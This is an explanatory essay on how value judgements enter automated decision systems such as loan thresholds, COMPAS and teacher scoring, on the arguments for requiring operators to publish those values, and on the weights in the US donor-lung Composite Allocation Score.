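# Explaining the value judgements and refusals of automated decision systems

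## How value judgements enter decision software, and what explaining a refusal means

An automated decision system is software that makes a decision about a person or a request, or that produces the score on which a human then decides. Lenders use such systems to grant or refuse credit, transplant networks to order a waiting list, child welfare agencies to choose which families to visit, and computer administrators to control who can open a file. Under the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, which sets out when federal departments must follow the country's rules on automation, software counts if it replaces or assists somebody's judgement. Even a few hand-written rules can count, and so can a program that only shows an officer a score before the officer decides. A program that applies a criterion the law has already fixed, such as a minimum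 age of 18, does not count.

A normative assumption is a judgement about what is good, fair or important that the makers of a decision system build into it, often as a number such as a weight, a target or a cut-off. A refusal is a decision not to give someone what they asked for, such as a loan, a file or an answer from a chatbot. It depends on these assumptions as well as on the facts about the person.

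### Where the judgements enter

In *When is automated decision making legitimate?*, Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan distinguish three things that people call "automation". Programmers may translate an existing policy into code. They may train a model to reproduce the informal judgements people made in the past, as some essay-grading software does. Or they may have a computer search old records for patterns that predict an outcome, and base decisions on the prediction. Even translating a policy into code leaves room for judgement, because policies are often vague and programmers end up making policy when they have to make them exact.

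Credit scoring usually relies on prediction. *Values and inductive risk in machine learning modelling* (Karaca, 2021) works through a textbook version, in which the software multiplies each financial figure for an applicant (income, savings, past debts) by a weight and adds the results into a score. It approves the loan if the score exceeds a threshold. Machine learning finds the weights by testing them on data from past customers and adjusting them to reduce errors.

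Someone must first choose the target, i.e. what the software should predict. Lenders want to know who will repay, which they can at least observe afterwards. Employers have a harder choice because they must define a good employee. Kasirzadeh (2019), in *Mathematical Decisions & Non-causal Elements of Explainable AI*, imagines Nora, a competent applicant whom a hiring algorithm rejects. If staff turnover is costly, the company may have defined a good employee as one who stays a long time, and the software will then have scored Nora on how long she would stay rather than how well she would do the work. Such proxies have a poor record. Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, mention notorious examples, including health costs used in place of health needs and a school's past results used in place of a student's own.

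A lender's software is trained on the repayment histories of people the lender approved, which don't show whether the people it turned away would have repaid. If the records reflect discrimination, Karaca points out, training cannot correct it, because the software measures its errors against those same records.

Value judgements also affect the weights. A mathematical procedure finds the weights by minimising total error, but somebody has to decide how serious each kind of error is. In Karaca's example, a bank can reject a customer who would have repaid or accept one who defaults. A bank that prizes risk-taking will give more importance to wrongful rejections, while one that prizes security will give more importance to defaults, so the two banks can end up with different weights from identical records.

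Exceptions are easier to overlook because they show up only as something missing. Barocas and colleagues retell the case of an assessor who visited a person to determine whether they qualified for a state-provided caregiver. One field asked about foot problems, and the assessor entered no problems because the person was an amputee. A human reviewer with some discretion would have seen that this answer defeated the purpose of the question, but the software had no way to record the amputation. A designer who leaves out a field for unusual cases also decides, probably without noticing, who will be harmed when one occurs.

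### One loan and two thresholds

The threshold shows the mixture of prediction and value most clearly, because the arithmetic is short. Let *p* be the chance that an applicant defaults. Suppose a repaid loan earns the lender 10 and a default loses 90. Approving then brings in, on average, 10(1 − *p*) − 90*p*, while refusing brings in nothing. Approval pays when

*p* < 10 / (10 + 90) = 10%.

Now suppose that the lender, or a regulator, decides that turning away someone who would have repaid is a harm in itself, and sets that harm at 20. Refusing is no longer free: it costs 20(1 − *p*) on average. Approval is the better choice when 10(1 − *p*) − 90*p* is greater than −20(1 − *p*), which works out as

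*p* < (10 + 20) / (10 + 20 + 90) = 25%.

An applicant with an 18% chance of default is refused a loan if the limit is 10% and gets one if it is 25%. Her finances and the software's prediction are the same in both cases, and only the value judgement behind the limit differs. The 10% limit is not neutral, since it follows from giving no weight to the applicant's own loss.

In general, the threshold equals the cost of a wrongful refusal divided by the sum of the costs of both errors. *A Hybrid Statistical Learning Framework for Capability-Based Decision Support in Manufacturing* (2026) uses the same fraction to govern approvals in a factory. The classic treatment is Elkan's *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (2001). Elkan holds that any economically reasonable table of costs for lending must give the same value to refusing an applicant who would have repaid and refusing one who would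 not, because the bank's cash flow is the same in both cases. The harm of 20 deliberately breaks that rule. It represents a loss to the applicant that never appears in the lender's books, so accounting alone cannot supply the figure.

Software also comes with a default threshold. *Post-tuning the decision threshold for cost-sensitive learning*, part of the documentation for the popular programming library scikit-learn, gives the default as a probability of 0.5, which by the fraction above amounts to treating both mistakes as equally bad. Its example uses German credit records on 1,000 people and a table that penalizes approving a bad risk five times as heavily as refusing a good one. With the default threshold, the model's penalty on the test cases was 232. When the developers changed only the threshold, the penalty fell to 134.

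At a ratio of five to one, the formula gives a threshold of 1/6, or about 17%, but the automatic search produced 2%. The formula holds only if the model's probabilities are accurate, and apparently they were not. A badly placed threshold can therefore result from inaccurate estimates as well as from a contestable value judgement, and an outsider who sees only the refusal cannot tell which.

### Inductive risk

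Philosophers of science debated the role of value judgements long before loan decisions were automated. Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, observed that evidence never completely verifies a hypothesis. Scientists therefore have to decide when the evidence is strong enough, and that depends on how bad each possible mistake would be. We need much more confidence to accept that a drug contains no lethal dose of a toxic ingredient than to accept that a batch of belt buckles is free of defects. Carl Hempel later called the risk of error in moving from incomplete evidence to a conclusion "inductive risk".

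Richard Jeffrey raised the best-known objection in 1956, as Karaca recounts. Jeffrey held that scientists need not accept or reject hypotheses. Their job is to supply probabilities and leave the decisions to the people who act on them. For example, if a polio vaccine contains active virus, the consequences of giving it to a child are very different from those of giving it to a monkey, so no single verdict on the vaccine would suit both the doctor and the veterinarian. Rudner had anticipated this objection and argued that settling on a probability already means accepting a hypothesis about what the probability is.

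Jeffrey's division of labour is at least partly workable for decision software. Elkan in effect recommends it when he advises training the model on the data as they stand and applying the costs explicitly afterwards. This puts one value judgement into one number that people can inspect. It doesn't address the choice of target or records, which people make before the model estimates any probability. Somebody also still has to choose the number, and for this reason *Explainable AI Isn't Enough!*, by Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), treats the choice of how much inductive risk to accept as an ethical decision.

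*Training Language Models To Be Coherent Decision-Makers* (2026) includes test questions for the language models behind chatbots. In one question, a student has passed none of nine courses. The question gives the cost of missing a student in trouble but not the cost of an unnecessary intervention. The correct answer is to report a probability, point out the missing cost and make no decision. Even a record this poor isn't enough to decide whether to intervene, because the probability threshold for intervening depends on both costs.

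### Explanation and justification

An explanation describes how a decision came about, while a justification gives reasons why the rule or standard behind it is acceptable. A lender that says "We put your risk of default at 18% and our limit is 10%" is explaining a refusal. If it adds "Our limit is 10% because a higher one would endanger our depositors' savings", it is trying to justify the limit, though the applicant may well find the justification poor. Brandes (2026), in *Record Sufficiency*, adopts this distinction for the records that organisations keep of their decisions. Lyons, Velloso and Miller (2021), in *Conceptualising Contestability*, note that the decision maker and the person subject to the decision may disagree about what counts as a useful justification.

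Fully explaining a rule does not justify it. In an example from Barocas and colleagues, a coach picks a track team by the colour of the runners' sneakers. The coach can apply this rule with perfect consistency and explain every choice, yet have no good reason for any of them. Explanations can also fail by being untrue. In Kasirzadeh's example, Nora wants an explanation that is true as well as coherent. Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation reports what actually produced the decision.

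One of the two common forms of explanation in this field is the counterfactual, which states what would have had to be different for the decision to change, such as "with $5,000 more income, you would have got the loan". A program can generate one without looking inside the model, by finding the smallest change to the applicant's data that would change the decision. Many such statements can be true of one refusal, as Huang and Grote stress, so whoever picks the one to send has some power over what the applicant learns. The usual method varies only the applicant's data and keeps the threshold fixed, so it will never produce "with a limit of 25%, you would have got the loan", even though that is just as true of the applicant at 18%.

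Feature attributions are scores for how much each input counted. In a weighted sum like Karaca's, anyone with the formula can calculate them by multiplying each input's value by its weight. For models too complex to read, methods such as LIME take a single case, make small changes to its inputs, observe how the output changes, and fit a simple approximation of the model around that case. Similarly, US credit law requires lenders to state their principal reasons, the few factors that counted most against an applicant.

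### Getting a different answer

What can a refused person do with an explanation? Recourse means steps that a person can take to get a different decision next time: "pay off the car loan and apply again". Contestability is the ability to show that a decision was wrong and have it overturned: "that unpaid debt belongs to someone else". Freiesleben and colleagues put the difference in terms of what each presumes. A person who seeks recourse takes the decision to be correct and tries to change the facts, whereas a person who contests it takes the facts to be on her side. (Usage varies. The Government of Canada's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making (Canada)* (2019) has "recourse" for ways to challenge a decision, which here would be contestability.)

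The same information rarely helps someone both plan for next time and contest a refusal. Huang and Grote imagine Kenji, a job applicant rejected by a hiring model that would have accepted him if he had one more year of experience, and also if he were white. Knowing about the experience helps him plan, but he needs to know about the role of race to have grounds to demand that the company revoke its decision. He is unlikely to learn this if the company tells him only the smallest change that would have led to his acceptance.

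Freiesleben and colleagues are more sceptical still. They argue that counterfactuals and LIME can show at most that the model errs somewhere near the applicant's case, which is weak ground for reversing the decision about her. Better evidence would be a mistake in her file, a relevant fact that the system ignored, or a set of equally well-supported models that disagree about her. She could use any of these to hold the lender to its own standards, but Freiesleben and colleagues deliberately set aside disputes about the standards themselves. So if the estimate of 18% is sound and her file is accurate and complete, the applicant in the loan example has no such grounds for contesting the decision. She objects to the 10% limit itself, and needs the lender to justify it.

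### Refusals in the open and restrictions out of sight

All of this supposes that the person knows about the decision, since people don't ask for reasons for a choice they never noticed. A restriction is a limit on what someone gets, such as a weaker service or reduced visibility, whether or not anyone tells them. A bank that sends a rejection letter refuses openly, but a social network can show a user's posts to fewer people without telling them. When Diakopoulos wrote *Accountability in Algorithmic Decision Making*, most of the public did not know that software selected what appeared in Facebook's news feed.

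Many companies that offer chatbots run a safety classifier, a separate program that checks requests to an AI model, or its answers, and can block them. After a block, the company can tell the user that it will not answer, or it can use a fallback, which means passing the request to another, usually less capable, model. If the company does not mention the switch, the user gets a worse answer and may take it for the best one available.

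Notifying someone of a decision does not by itself explain it. Online platforms in the European Union must give users reasons when they restrict content. Brandes examined 25 of these statements, each from a different platform, using a language model for the first round of coding. Eighteen had no free text explaining why the item fell under the rule.

### Who is asking

A person who has been refused wants a short explanation that is true of her own case and that she can act on without training in statistics. An operator, such as a caseworker with a score on the screen, needs to know when to depart from the score. To judge that, the operator must know what the software counts and what it has no field for. The assessor's entry about the amputee's feet would have hidden this from anyone who handled the case later.

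Auditors look for patterns across many decisions, so a single explanation, even a faithful one, is of little use to them. They need error rates for different groups and, preferably, the chance to run their own cases. Diakopoulos proposed a law that would let outsiders test government algorithms with their own data, such as two records that differ only in race, and see the results.

The public wants to know whether an institution should be using the system at all, and on what terms. Few citizens can check a model's reliability themselves, so Huang and Grote favour a division of labour in which experts produce the evidence and everyone else is entitled to assurance that it exists and meets a proper standard. The disclosure this requires may depend on the stakes. Sullivan argues in *Inductive risk, understanding, and opaque machine learning models* that greater inductive risk calls for more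 transparency. Disclosure need not mean publishing source code. Diakopoulos observes that carmakers disclose crash-test results without revealing how they engineered the car. A lender could likewise publish its limit and the costs behind it (the 10, the 90 and, if there is one, the 20) and keep the rest of its model private.

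## The argument for making value judgements public

A lender could publish its limit and the costs behind it. Should it have to? Several philosophers and legal scholars think that whoever runs decision software ought to state the values in it and defend them. They start from different places and would publish somewhat different things, but together their work supplies an argument with five premises:

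1. The makers of decision software cannot avoid building value judgements into it.
2. Reasonable people disagree about these judgements.
3. Anyone with power over people who disagree owes them a justification in terms they could accept.
4. People cannot assess a justification unless they know which values the software follows, how it applies them and how well it works.
5. The cost of publishing this much is tolerable.

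If all five are true, whoever runs the software should publish its values and the reasons for them.

### Premise 1: value judgements are unavoidable

In a 2018 Pew Research Center survey, 40% of people thought that computer programs could make decisions without human bias. Johnson, in *Are Algorithms Value-Free?*, argues that even an ideal engineer, free of self-interest and commercial pressure, could not keep values out of a program's design. Johnson considers three ways to understand the survey response. People may think that software just applies mathematics to facts, which is plainly wrong because the data come from a society with injustices. They may think that engineers do their best with flawed data and keep values out of the design, or that an ideal engineer could do so.

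Johnson starts from an old problem about evidence. Any set of past cases fits more than one general rule, so a program that learns from cases needs another assumption to choose between the rules. Engineers supply one when they pick a type of model or a way of measuring errors. Someone who believes in value-free software can accept this and insist that engineers use only assumptions that help to find the truth, such as a preference for simple and consistent models. Johnson replies, following the philosopher Helen Longino, that even these preferences can bring social values with them. In 1992, for example, the US drug regulator approved the sleeping pill Ambien with the same recommended dose for men and women, though the trials had not accounted for average differences in metabolism between the sexes. Twenty years later, researchers found that doctors were prescribing women nearly twice as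 much as they should, and many women still had enough of the drug in their bodies the next morning to impair their driving. One dose is simpler than two, but it looked adequate only because the researchers had taken the male body as the standard case.

Johnson's other argument is from inductive risk. Software that recognises human shapes can acceptably be wrong a quarter of the time if it only switches on office lights, but not if it steers a car.

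Engineers must also decide how the mistakes should fall on different groups. COMPAS is a program that US courts use to estimate whether defendants will reoffend. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica analysed more than 7,000 uses of the program and found that it wrongly labelled black defendants as future criminals at almost twice the rate of white defendants. Researchers then showed that three sensible tests of fairness conflict. The tests require that the label "high risk" be equally reliable in both groups, that the program wrongly label the same share of non-reoffenders in each group, and that it miss the same share of reoffenders in each.

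A small invented example shows why. Take two groups of 100 defendants. The police will rearrest 50 people in the first group and 20 in the second. Suppose that in each group the program labels 60% of these people high-risk, and that 60% of those it labels high-risk are rearrested. In the first group it labels 50 people, 30 of them correctly, so it wrongly labels 20 of the 50 who are not rearrested, or 40%. In the second group it labels 20 people, 12 of them correctly, so it wrongly labels 8 of the 80 who are not rearrested, or 10%. This gap follows from the different rates of rearrest, not from a preference for the second group written into the program. Anyone who wants to close it has to give up one of the other two equalities, and arithmetic can't settle which one.

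One could object, as Jeffrey did to Rudner, that COMPAS only supplies a probability and the judge supplies the values. The company's guide uses the score only in the first step, assessment, and leaves interpretation and planning to practitioners. But Johnson points to evidence that the scores still influence judges. She leaves open whether an ideal reasoner that only updated probabilities could be free of values, but most programs in use also sort people or make the decision.

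The argument for publicity needs only the claim that targets, thresholds and tests of fairness carry social values. Her boldest claim, that a preference for simplicity can carry them too, is harder to establish. But if she is right, researchers may hold values they can't disclose because they haven't noticed them. The Ambien researchers, for example, could hardly have listed "men are the standard case" among their values, because they presumably didn't realise they held it. A useful disclosure would have to include the choices themselves, such as the single dose and the patients it was tested on, so that other people can find the values in them.

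### Premise 2: reasonable people disagree

Some online lenders look at how fast applicants scroll through the website, or whether they use capital letters correctly on the form, because these habits correlate with repaying loans. Binns (2017), in *Algorithmic Accountability and Public Reason*, separates doubts about knowledge from moral doubts about such methods. The first is whether a correlation is good enough if nobody knows what causes it. The second is whether it is fair to judge a person by what other people with the same habits have done, even if the correlation is solid.

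The same questions come up in car insurance. Women may on average drive more responsibly than men, but being a woman isn't what makes somebody a careful driver. Well-informed people of good will disagree about whether insurers should price by sex, and an insurer that does so has already taken a side on their behalf. This premise seems to me too obvious to need much defence, and the critics of publicity tend to rely on it themselves.

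### Premise 3: power over people who disagree needs a justification they could accept

For Binns, a bank is accountable to an applicant if it must justify its decision to her and may face some sanction if she finds the justification inadequate. This leaves open what counts as adequate. The bank might cite the past success of its machine learning methods, the scientific rigour of its psychometric test or, in Binns's fanciful example, divine providence. Accountability becomes a formality if the bank's own standards decide whether the justification is adequate, but if the applicant's standards decide, anyone with unusual views can reject even the most accurate and scrupulous system.

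Binns takes a solution from political philosophy called "public reason", the idea that the rules we impose on one another must rest on principles that all reasonable people could share, such as equal basic liberty or equality of opportunity. Even if the Pope had direct access to God's will, that wouldn't justify a state in coercing atheists on the basis of Catholic doctrine. The same constraint applies to complaints about decisions. Suppose that landlords used to favour tenants of a certain religion, and a rental agency removes this bias from its scoring software. A tenant who benefited from the bias may now find it harder to get a flat, but has no complaint that others need to accept.

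This rules out some bad reasons but often leaves several good ones. In the loan example, a lender might set the harm of a wrongful refusal at 0 to protect its depositors' savings, or at 20 or 50 to promote equal opportunity. The highest acceptable chance of default would then be 10%, 25% or 40%. All three figures can be justified by values that most people share, and public reason doesn't determine which to use.

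Publishing value judgements may therefore not settle disputes about them. Binns admits that public reason is only a partial answer and that its exact content remains in dispute. The philosophers Michele Loi, Andrea Ferrario and Eleonora Viganò want designers to publish their choices but expect the disputes to continue. They want the public to be able to argue about the choices and get them revised, and they don't require designers to produce a justification that persuades everyone. I think this position is more defensible, though it weakens the premise to the claim that people are owed reasons they can examine and dispute, and a court, regulator or legislature still has to decide who is right.

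Philosophers developed public reason mainly for laws, and few people object when a dating service sorts people by sex, so the argument may not apply to every private company. *The Right to Explanation* (Vredenburgh, 2021) offers a workable boundary. Its argument covers institutions, public or private, that have power over people who cannot realistically avoid them, including those that control access to important goods. Banks and large employers probably qualify, but a dating service probably doesn't. Vredenburgh also asks for less than Binns. Decision makers must give the rule and the main reasons for it, but not every citizen has to find those reasons adequate.

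In *Algorithms, Agency, and Respect for Persons*, Rubel, Castro and Pham (2020) base their argument on respect for autonomy, which is people's ability to decide what matters to them and to live accordingly. Their main example is IMPACT, a scoring system that Washington, D.C. introduced to find ineffective teachers. The city fired roughly the lowest-scoring 2% in 2010 and 5% in 2011. A large part of the score was an estimate of how much each teacher had contributed to pupils' test results, although the American Statistical Association says teachers account for only about 1% to 14% of the variation in such results.

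Rubel and colleagues accept that a school may fire bad teachers, even though this harms them. But they say a school wrongs a teacher if it fires her under a system she could not reasonably endorse. Whether she could endorse it depends on how reliable the system is, whether it scores her on things she is responsible for, and how much is at stake. She might welcome an unreliable score as private feedback but could hardly accept it as grounds for dismissal, especially if her pupils did badly because their classroom had no air conditioning. A later book chapter, *What Can Agents Reasonably Endorse?*, traces this test to Kant and to Derek Parfit's principle that it is wrong to treat people in ways they could not rationally consent to.

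IMPACT fails the test whether or not the city publishes anything, since a city can be fully open about a system that no teacher could endorse. To argue from respect to publicity, Rubel and colleagues add that people need information both to act and to understand their own lives. Houston's schools also used test-based scores to dismiss teachers. The developer kept its algorithms secret, so teachers could not check their scores. When the district found a mistake, it refused to correct the score, because a new analysis would be expensive and might change everyone else's scores. Knowing how the scores worked could have helped teachers adapt their lessons or fight their dismissal. Even a teacher who could do neither has a claim to know whether the score used to dismiss her measured her teaching.

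The Houston case also shows why the duty should fall on whoever runs the software as well as on its developer. Rubel and colleagues illustrate what they call "agency laundering" with a business owner who hires a consultant, knowing that the consultant will recommend replacing the older staff, and then points to the report when the staff complain. In their view, the Houston district, which had the authority to fire teachers, did something similar by leaving the decision to the score and praising its rigour. An employer that has to defend the standard in its own name cannot shift responsibility so easily.

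Managers and committees can be just as opaque as software, and Vredenburgh's argument covers them too. She begins with Kafka's *The Trial*, in which officials arrest and eventually execute Josef K. without ever telling him the charge, and her argument applies to any institution of that kind. Rubel and colleagues likewise accept that committees can commit all the wrongs they describe. They add that people trust mathematical models too readily, hesitate to criticise what they can't follow, and run into intellectual property rights that protect models but not committees. If anything, the opacity of committees is a reason to ask more of them.

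### Premise 4: naming the features behind one decision is not enough

Lazar, in *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation*, argues that people must be able to know about and challenge the power that governs them. To do this, they may need to know more than what would have changed a decision. Suppose a lender tells a refused applicant that she would have got the loan with $5,000 more income. Loi, Ferrario and Viganò point out that this explanation takes income for granted as a proper basis for the decision. It gives her no reason to think that the lender should judge anybody by income, and mentioning more features would not give her one.

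A single decision also doesn't show how errors are distributed across a population. If the software uses postcodes, and postcodes correlate with race, it can disadvantage one race without race appearing in any explanation. An applicant may also learn that she would have got the loan if she were of another race. This looks like unfair discrimination, but the designers may have used race to even out the error rates between groups. To judge whether that was a good reason, she would need to know about that aim and see the error rates.

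People can sometimes tell at once from a list of features that something is wrong. Selbst and Barocas (2018), in *The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines*, discuss a model that had learned to treat asthma as a sign of lower risk in patients with pneumonia. In the hospital records, patients with asthma had done better because they came in earlier and got faster, more focused treatment. Anyone who knows a little about asthma can spot the problem. But many patterns are merely strange. One study found that employees who had installed their own web browser stayed longer in their jobs. It isn't intuitively clear whether that is a fair basis for hiring, and much of the value of machine learning lies in finding patterns that nobody would have guessed. Selbst and Barocas therefore look to records of how people developed the model to find out why its rules are what they are.

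Loi and co-authors call their proposal "design publicity". It requires the operator to publish the goal of the system and the values that limit it, explain how the designers translated these into something a computer can measure, and report how well the system performs. The operator also has to show that it applies the same system to everyone, and announce when retraining changes the system.

Their example is a stadium that uses face recognition to keep out terrorists. The owners want to prevent an attack without too much disruption and without unfairness to any group. The vendor might disclose that, in translating this goal into a system, it counts admitting a terrorist as exactly as bad as turning away a harmless fan, and takes fairness to mean equal error rates across races and genders. It would then report the actual error rates and say whose faces it used in the tests. Unlike the statement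 "Our system is safe and fair", these disclosures give critics something specific to challenge. A security expert can object that admitting a terrorist is far worse, and a campaigner can ask who compiled the database of suspects.

Selbst and Barocas would also document the options that the developers rejected, the limits on their money and data, and what happens after the software produces a score. One lender may build its model to minimise defaults and another to maximise profit. A credit union might send everyone with a predicted default risk between 40% and 60% to a loan officer, while another lender would refuse everyone above 50%. A predatory lender could use an honest lender's predictions to find poor people who will put up with excessive interest, and inspecting the model would not reveal this misuse.

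Evidence of unfair treatment may not be an adequate substitute for reasons, because people often need the reasons to recognise that they were treated unfairly. Vredenburgh discusses Kyle Behm, who applied for a series of low-skill service jobs in 2012 and 2013. Every application involved a personality test, and every employer rejected him. A friend told him that he had scored "red", the lowest result, and his father, a retired lawyer, filed a discrimination complaint. Most applicants don't have a lawyer in the family who could do this. An applicant rejected over a poor credit score is unlikely to see what is wrong with the decision unless the employer also has to say that it treats the score as a sign of trustworthiness, a doubtful claim that she can then dispute.

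Binns warns of "ritualised compliance", and a company could still publish an admirable list of values and carry on as before. Measurable definitions and performance figures are harder to fake because an auditor can check them. But the proposal also depends on institutions that publication does not create, since auditors need access and someone must be able to punish false claims. Vredenburgh makes a similar point about individuals. Someone who learns why the state denied them benefits cannot use that explanation to overturn the denial if there is no appeals process.

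Even a well-justified system will refuse loans to some people who would have repaid them. Loi and co-authors imagine one of these people asking for an exception. They compare this to a hospital that allocates scarce treatment by lottery, where the person in charge would wrong everyone else by skipping the lottery for the head physician's son. Drawing on John Rawls, they hold that using a justified system consistently justifies its individual results, including the unlucky ones. This is persuasive for bad luck in a prediction, but less so for the amputee whose care assessment recorded no foot problems, since applying that form consistently would only repeat the mistake. An exception announced in advance for every amputee would not be arbitrary, nor would it be a favour to whoever asks.

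### Premise 5: the cost is tolerable

If online lenders announced that they prefer applicants who use capital letters correctly, applicants would start using them correctly and the signal would soon be worthless. Vredenburgh answers this worry about gaming by asking decision makers to tell people what tends to cause the desired outcome, instead of which proxies the software uses. An applicant who pays off her debts because the lender rewards it does become a safer borrower.

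That reply works when both sides want roughly the same thing, but not for a terrorist at the stadium gate, whom the owners want to keep out however well he has studied the rules. In such cases, it helps to separate values from methods of detection. A terrorist who knows which facial features the cameras rely on can disguise them, but he gains very little from knowing how the owners weigh letting him in against turning away a harmless fan. Some cut-offs are awkward because they both reflect a value judgement and form part of a method of detection. If a bank announces the payment size above which it checks for fraud, thieves can avoid the checks by keeping each payment below it.

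Companies also object that publication would give away trade secrets. Selbst and Barocas suggest that companies could either publish their documentation, as in an impact assessment, or keep it internal until something such as a lawsuit triggers access. Private records protect secrets better and would have helped the Houston teachers in court, but the public can't debate them. A company that publishes its goals and the weight it gives to each error can usually keep its code and data secret.

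The objection from accuracy is more serious. If a complex model makes fewer mistakes than a simple one, people may be better off with the complex model and no reasons. Much of this conflict disappears if the duty is to disclose values, because a lender can state its goal and how it weighs different errors however complicated its model is. Binns observes that knowing whether a search engine aims at popularity, authenticity or novelty may matter more than knowing how it achieves that aim. Johnson's argument also applies here. Nobody can call a system accurate enough without deciding which mistakes matter, so accuracy cannot replace a statement of values.

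Some conflict remains, since a short account of a very complex model may mislead people about how it treats them. Vredenburgh would then look at what the system distributes. If it imposes serious harms or controls things people are entitled to, she would rule out opaque procedures that give them no chance to learn how to comply. If it hands out benefits, she would allow more abstract explanations. She also wants experts to help people, free of charge, to use what they are told, much as caseworkers help people through the welfare system.

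A general statement can be easy to produce and still useful. The Australian government used software to detect overpaid welfare benefits by spreading each person's annual income evenly over the year. Seasonal workers therefore appeared to have earned money in periods when they had no work, and many received mistaken debt notices. Vredenburgh writes that once campaigners had publicised the method, people could correct these mistakes without detailed information about their own cases.

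Other philosophers doubt that there is a right to explanation. Karlan and Kugelberg (2025), in *No Right to an Explanation*, argue that a general right is often unnecessary, unfeasible or poorly targeted. Taylor (2023), in *Explanation and The Right to Explanation*, argues that the explanations people want are difficult, if not impossible, to extract from automated systems, and recommends judging the systems by their outcomes. These objections are stronger against a duty to explain the inner workings of each decision than against a duty to publish values. If people at a lender chose how much weight to give a wrongful refusal, the lender can state that weight without extracting it from its model. Anyone who judges a system by its outcomes must also first say which outcomes are good, and for whom.

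The complaint about poor targeting counts against a duty that covers all software. The right that Vredenburgh defends does not apply when the stakes are low. A program that recommends films also contains value judgements, but a viewer who dislikes them can choose another film.

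## Donor lungs in the United States: a score with published weights

In the United States, a formula ranks the patients who could receive a deceased donor's lungs. The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN), which writes the country's transplant rules under the federal Health Resources and Services Administration (HRSA), publishes the formula and gives its weights to four decimal places. This comes close to the design publicity that Loi, Ferrario and Viganò call for.

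When lungs become available, software ranks the medically suitable patients by score. An organ procurement organisation, which recovers organs in its region, offers the lungs to the first patient's hospital and moves down the list if the hospital declines. Patients who rank too low receive no refusal. They keep waiting, and some die. The *OPTN/SRTR 2024 Annual Data Report*, by Valapour, Masotti and colleagues, counts 4,713 adults who spent time on the lung waiting list in 2024 and 3,375 who received a transplant.

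### The Lung Allocation Score

For nearly 18 years, until March 2023, the network used the Lung Allocation Score. It combined estimates of how many days a patient would live during the next year without a transplant and during the first year after one. Urgency, based on the first estimate, made up two thirds of the score, and survival after transplant made up one third. According to the minutes of the lung committee's October meeting (OPTN, 2020), one day less of expected survival on the waiting list counted as much as two days more after a transplant.

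Suppose Carla would live 100 days without a transplant and 300 with one, while David would live 140 days without and 360 with. David would gain more time (220 days against 200), so he would come first if all days counted equally. But the score counted waiting-list days double, which gives Carla 300 − 2 × 100 = 100 and David 360 − 2 × 140 = 80, so Carla comes first. The score therefore favoured people likely to die soon without a transplant, even when somebody else stood to gain more time.

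The score compared patients only within categories. The rules first sorted patients into ranked categories, such as "blood type identical, within 250 nautical miles" of the donor hospital, and then applied the score within each one. A patient 251 nautical miles away came after everyone in the nearer category, however ill she was.

### The Composite Allocation Score

On 9 March 2023 the network abolished the groups and gave every patient one score out of 100, the Composite Allocation Score. HRSA's guide to the calculation lists eight attributes. For each attribute, the patient gets a rating between 0 and 100%, which the software multiplies by a weight. The score is the sum of the results. These weights have applied since May 2026:

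| Attribute | Weight | Who gets the most points |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting-list survival | 23.6111 | Patients likely to die soonest without a transplant |
| Post-transplant survival | 23.6111 | Patients likely to live longest in the five years after one |
| Child | 18.8889 | Anyone who joined the list before turning 18 |
| Placement efficiency | 15.0000 | Patients at hospitals close to the donor |
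| Blood type | 4.7222 | Patients with type O |
| Antibodies | 4.7222 | Patients whose immune systems would reject most donors' organs |
| Height | 4.7222 | Patients whose size rules out most donors |
| Prior living donor | 4.7222 | Anyone who has donated an organ |

The formulas for the ratings contain value judgements too. The waiting-list rating is (25^(1 − *d*/365) − 1)/24, where *d* is the number of days the patient can expect to live in the next year without a transplant. Someone with 300 days gets 3% of the available points, someone with 200 days gets 14%, and someone with 100 days gets 39%. The designers chose a curve over a straight line because they wanted differences in life expectancy to matter most among patients who can't wait for another offer. The rating for post-transplant survival follows a straight line, so each extra day the patient can expect to live in the five years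 after surgery earns the same number of points.

The points for antibodies and height also follow a steep curve. A patient who is incompatible with half of all donors gets 9% of the points, and one who is incompatible with 90% gets 63%. Blood type works similarly. Type O patients can only use lungs from type O donors, about half of the total, and get all 4.7222 points, while type AB patients can use lungs from any donor and get none.

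Child status is all or nothing, so a patient who joins the list the day before turning 18 gets almost 19 points more than they would by joining on their birthday. Distance has the most complicated scale, though no distance rules a patient out. The rating is still 85% at 400 nautical miles, then drops to 25% at 1,000 and reaches zero at 5,181, the greatest distance between a donor hospital and a transplant hospital in the country.

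HRSA works through three invented patients. One, a 69-year-old who once donated an organ and can expect to live 200 days of the next year without new lungs, scores 40.7 points. Another, a 16-year-old, can expect to live 347 days and so gets almost no points for urgency, but scores 67.6 in total, including 18.9 for age and 14.1 for being very hard to match. These two would rarely compete for the same lungs, since one is 195 cm tall and the other 91 cm, but their totals show how far the score has moved from putting the sickest patients first.

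### How the network chose the weights

The network began by asking what weights its existing rules implied. RTI International, a research firm, used years of match data to estimate which weights in a points formula would most closely reproduce the old rankings. This is called revealed preference analysis, because it infers what people value from their choices. *Continuous Distribution of Lungs* (Alcorn, 2020) reports a weight of 81% for distance and 7% for waiting-list urgency.

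The 81% is easy to misread because it compares a patient at the donor's hospital with one 4,415 nautical miles away, which is probably too far for lungs to travel. The figure was far lower over more realistic distances, though still higher than for any other attribute. A weight is the number of points between the two ends of a scale, so it depends on where someone sets the ends.

The same caution applies to the current score. Waiting-list and post-transplant survival have equal weights, but about half of the adults on the list at the end of 2024 were expected to survive between 1,360 and 1,485 days after a transplant, a range that spans only 1.6 points in the score. A patient expected to live 100 days without a transplant gets 8.9 more points for urgency than one expected to live 335 days.

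The network then asked people what they wanted, using a method that Thomas Saaty developed, the analytic hierarchy process. It breaks a large decision into small comparisons:

1. The organisers arrange the attributes under broader goals. For lungs, they ended up with six items to compare, having combined blood type, antibodies and height into "candidate biology".
2. Each participant considers the items two at a time and says which matters more, on a scale from 1 (equally important) to 9 (extremely more important). Six items make 15 pairs.
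3. Software treats the answers as ratios and looks for the weights that fit them best.
4. The organisers combine the participants' weights.

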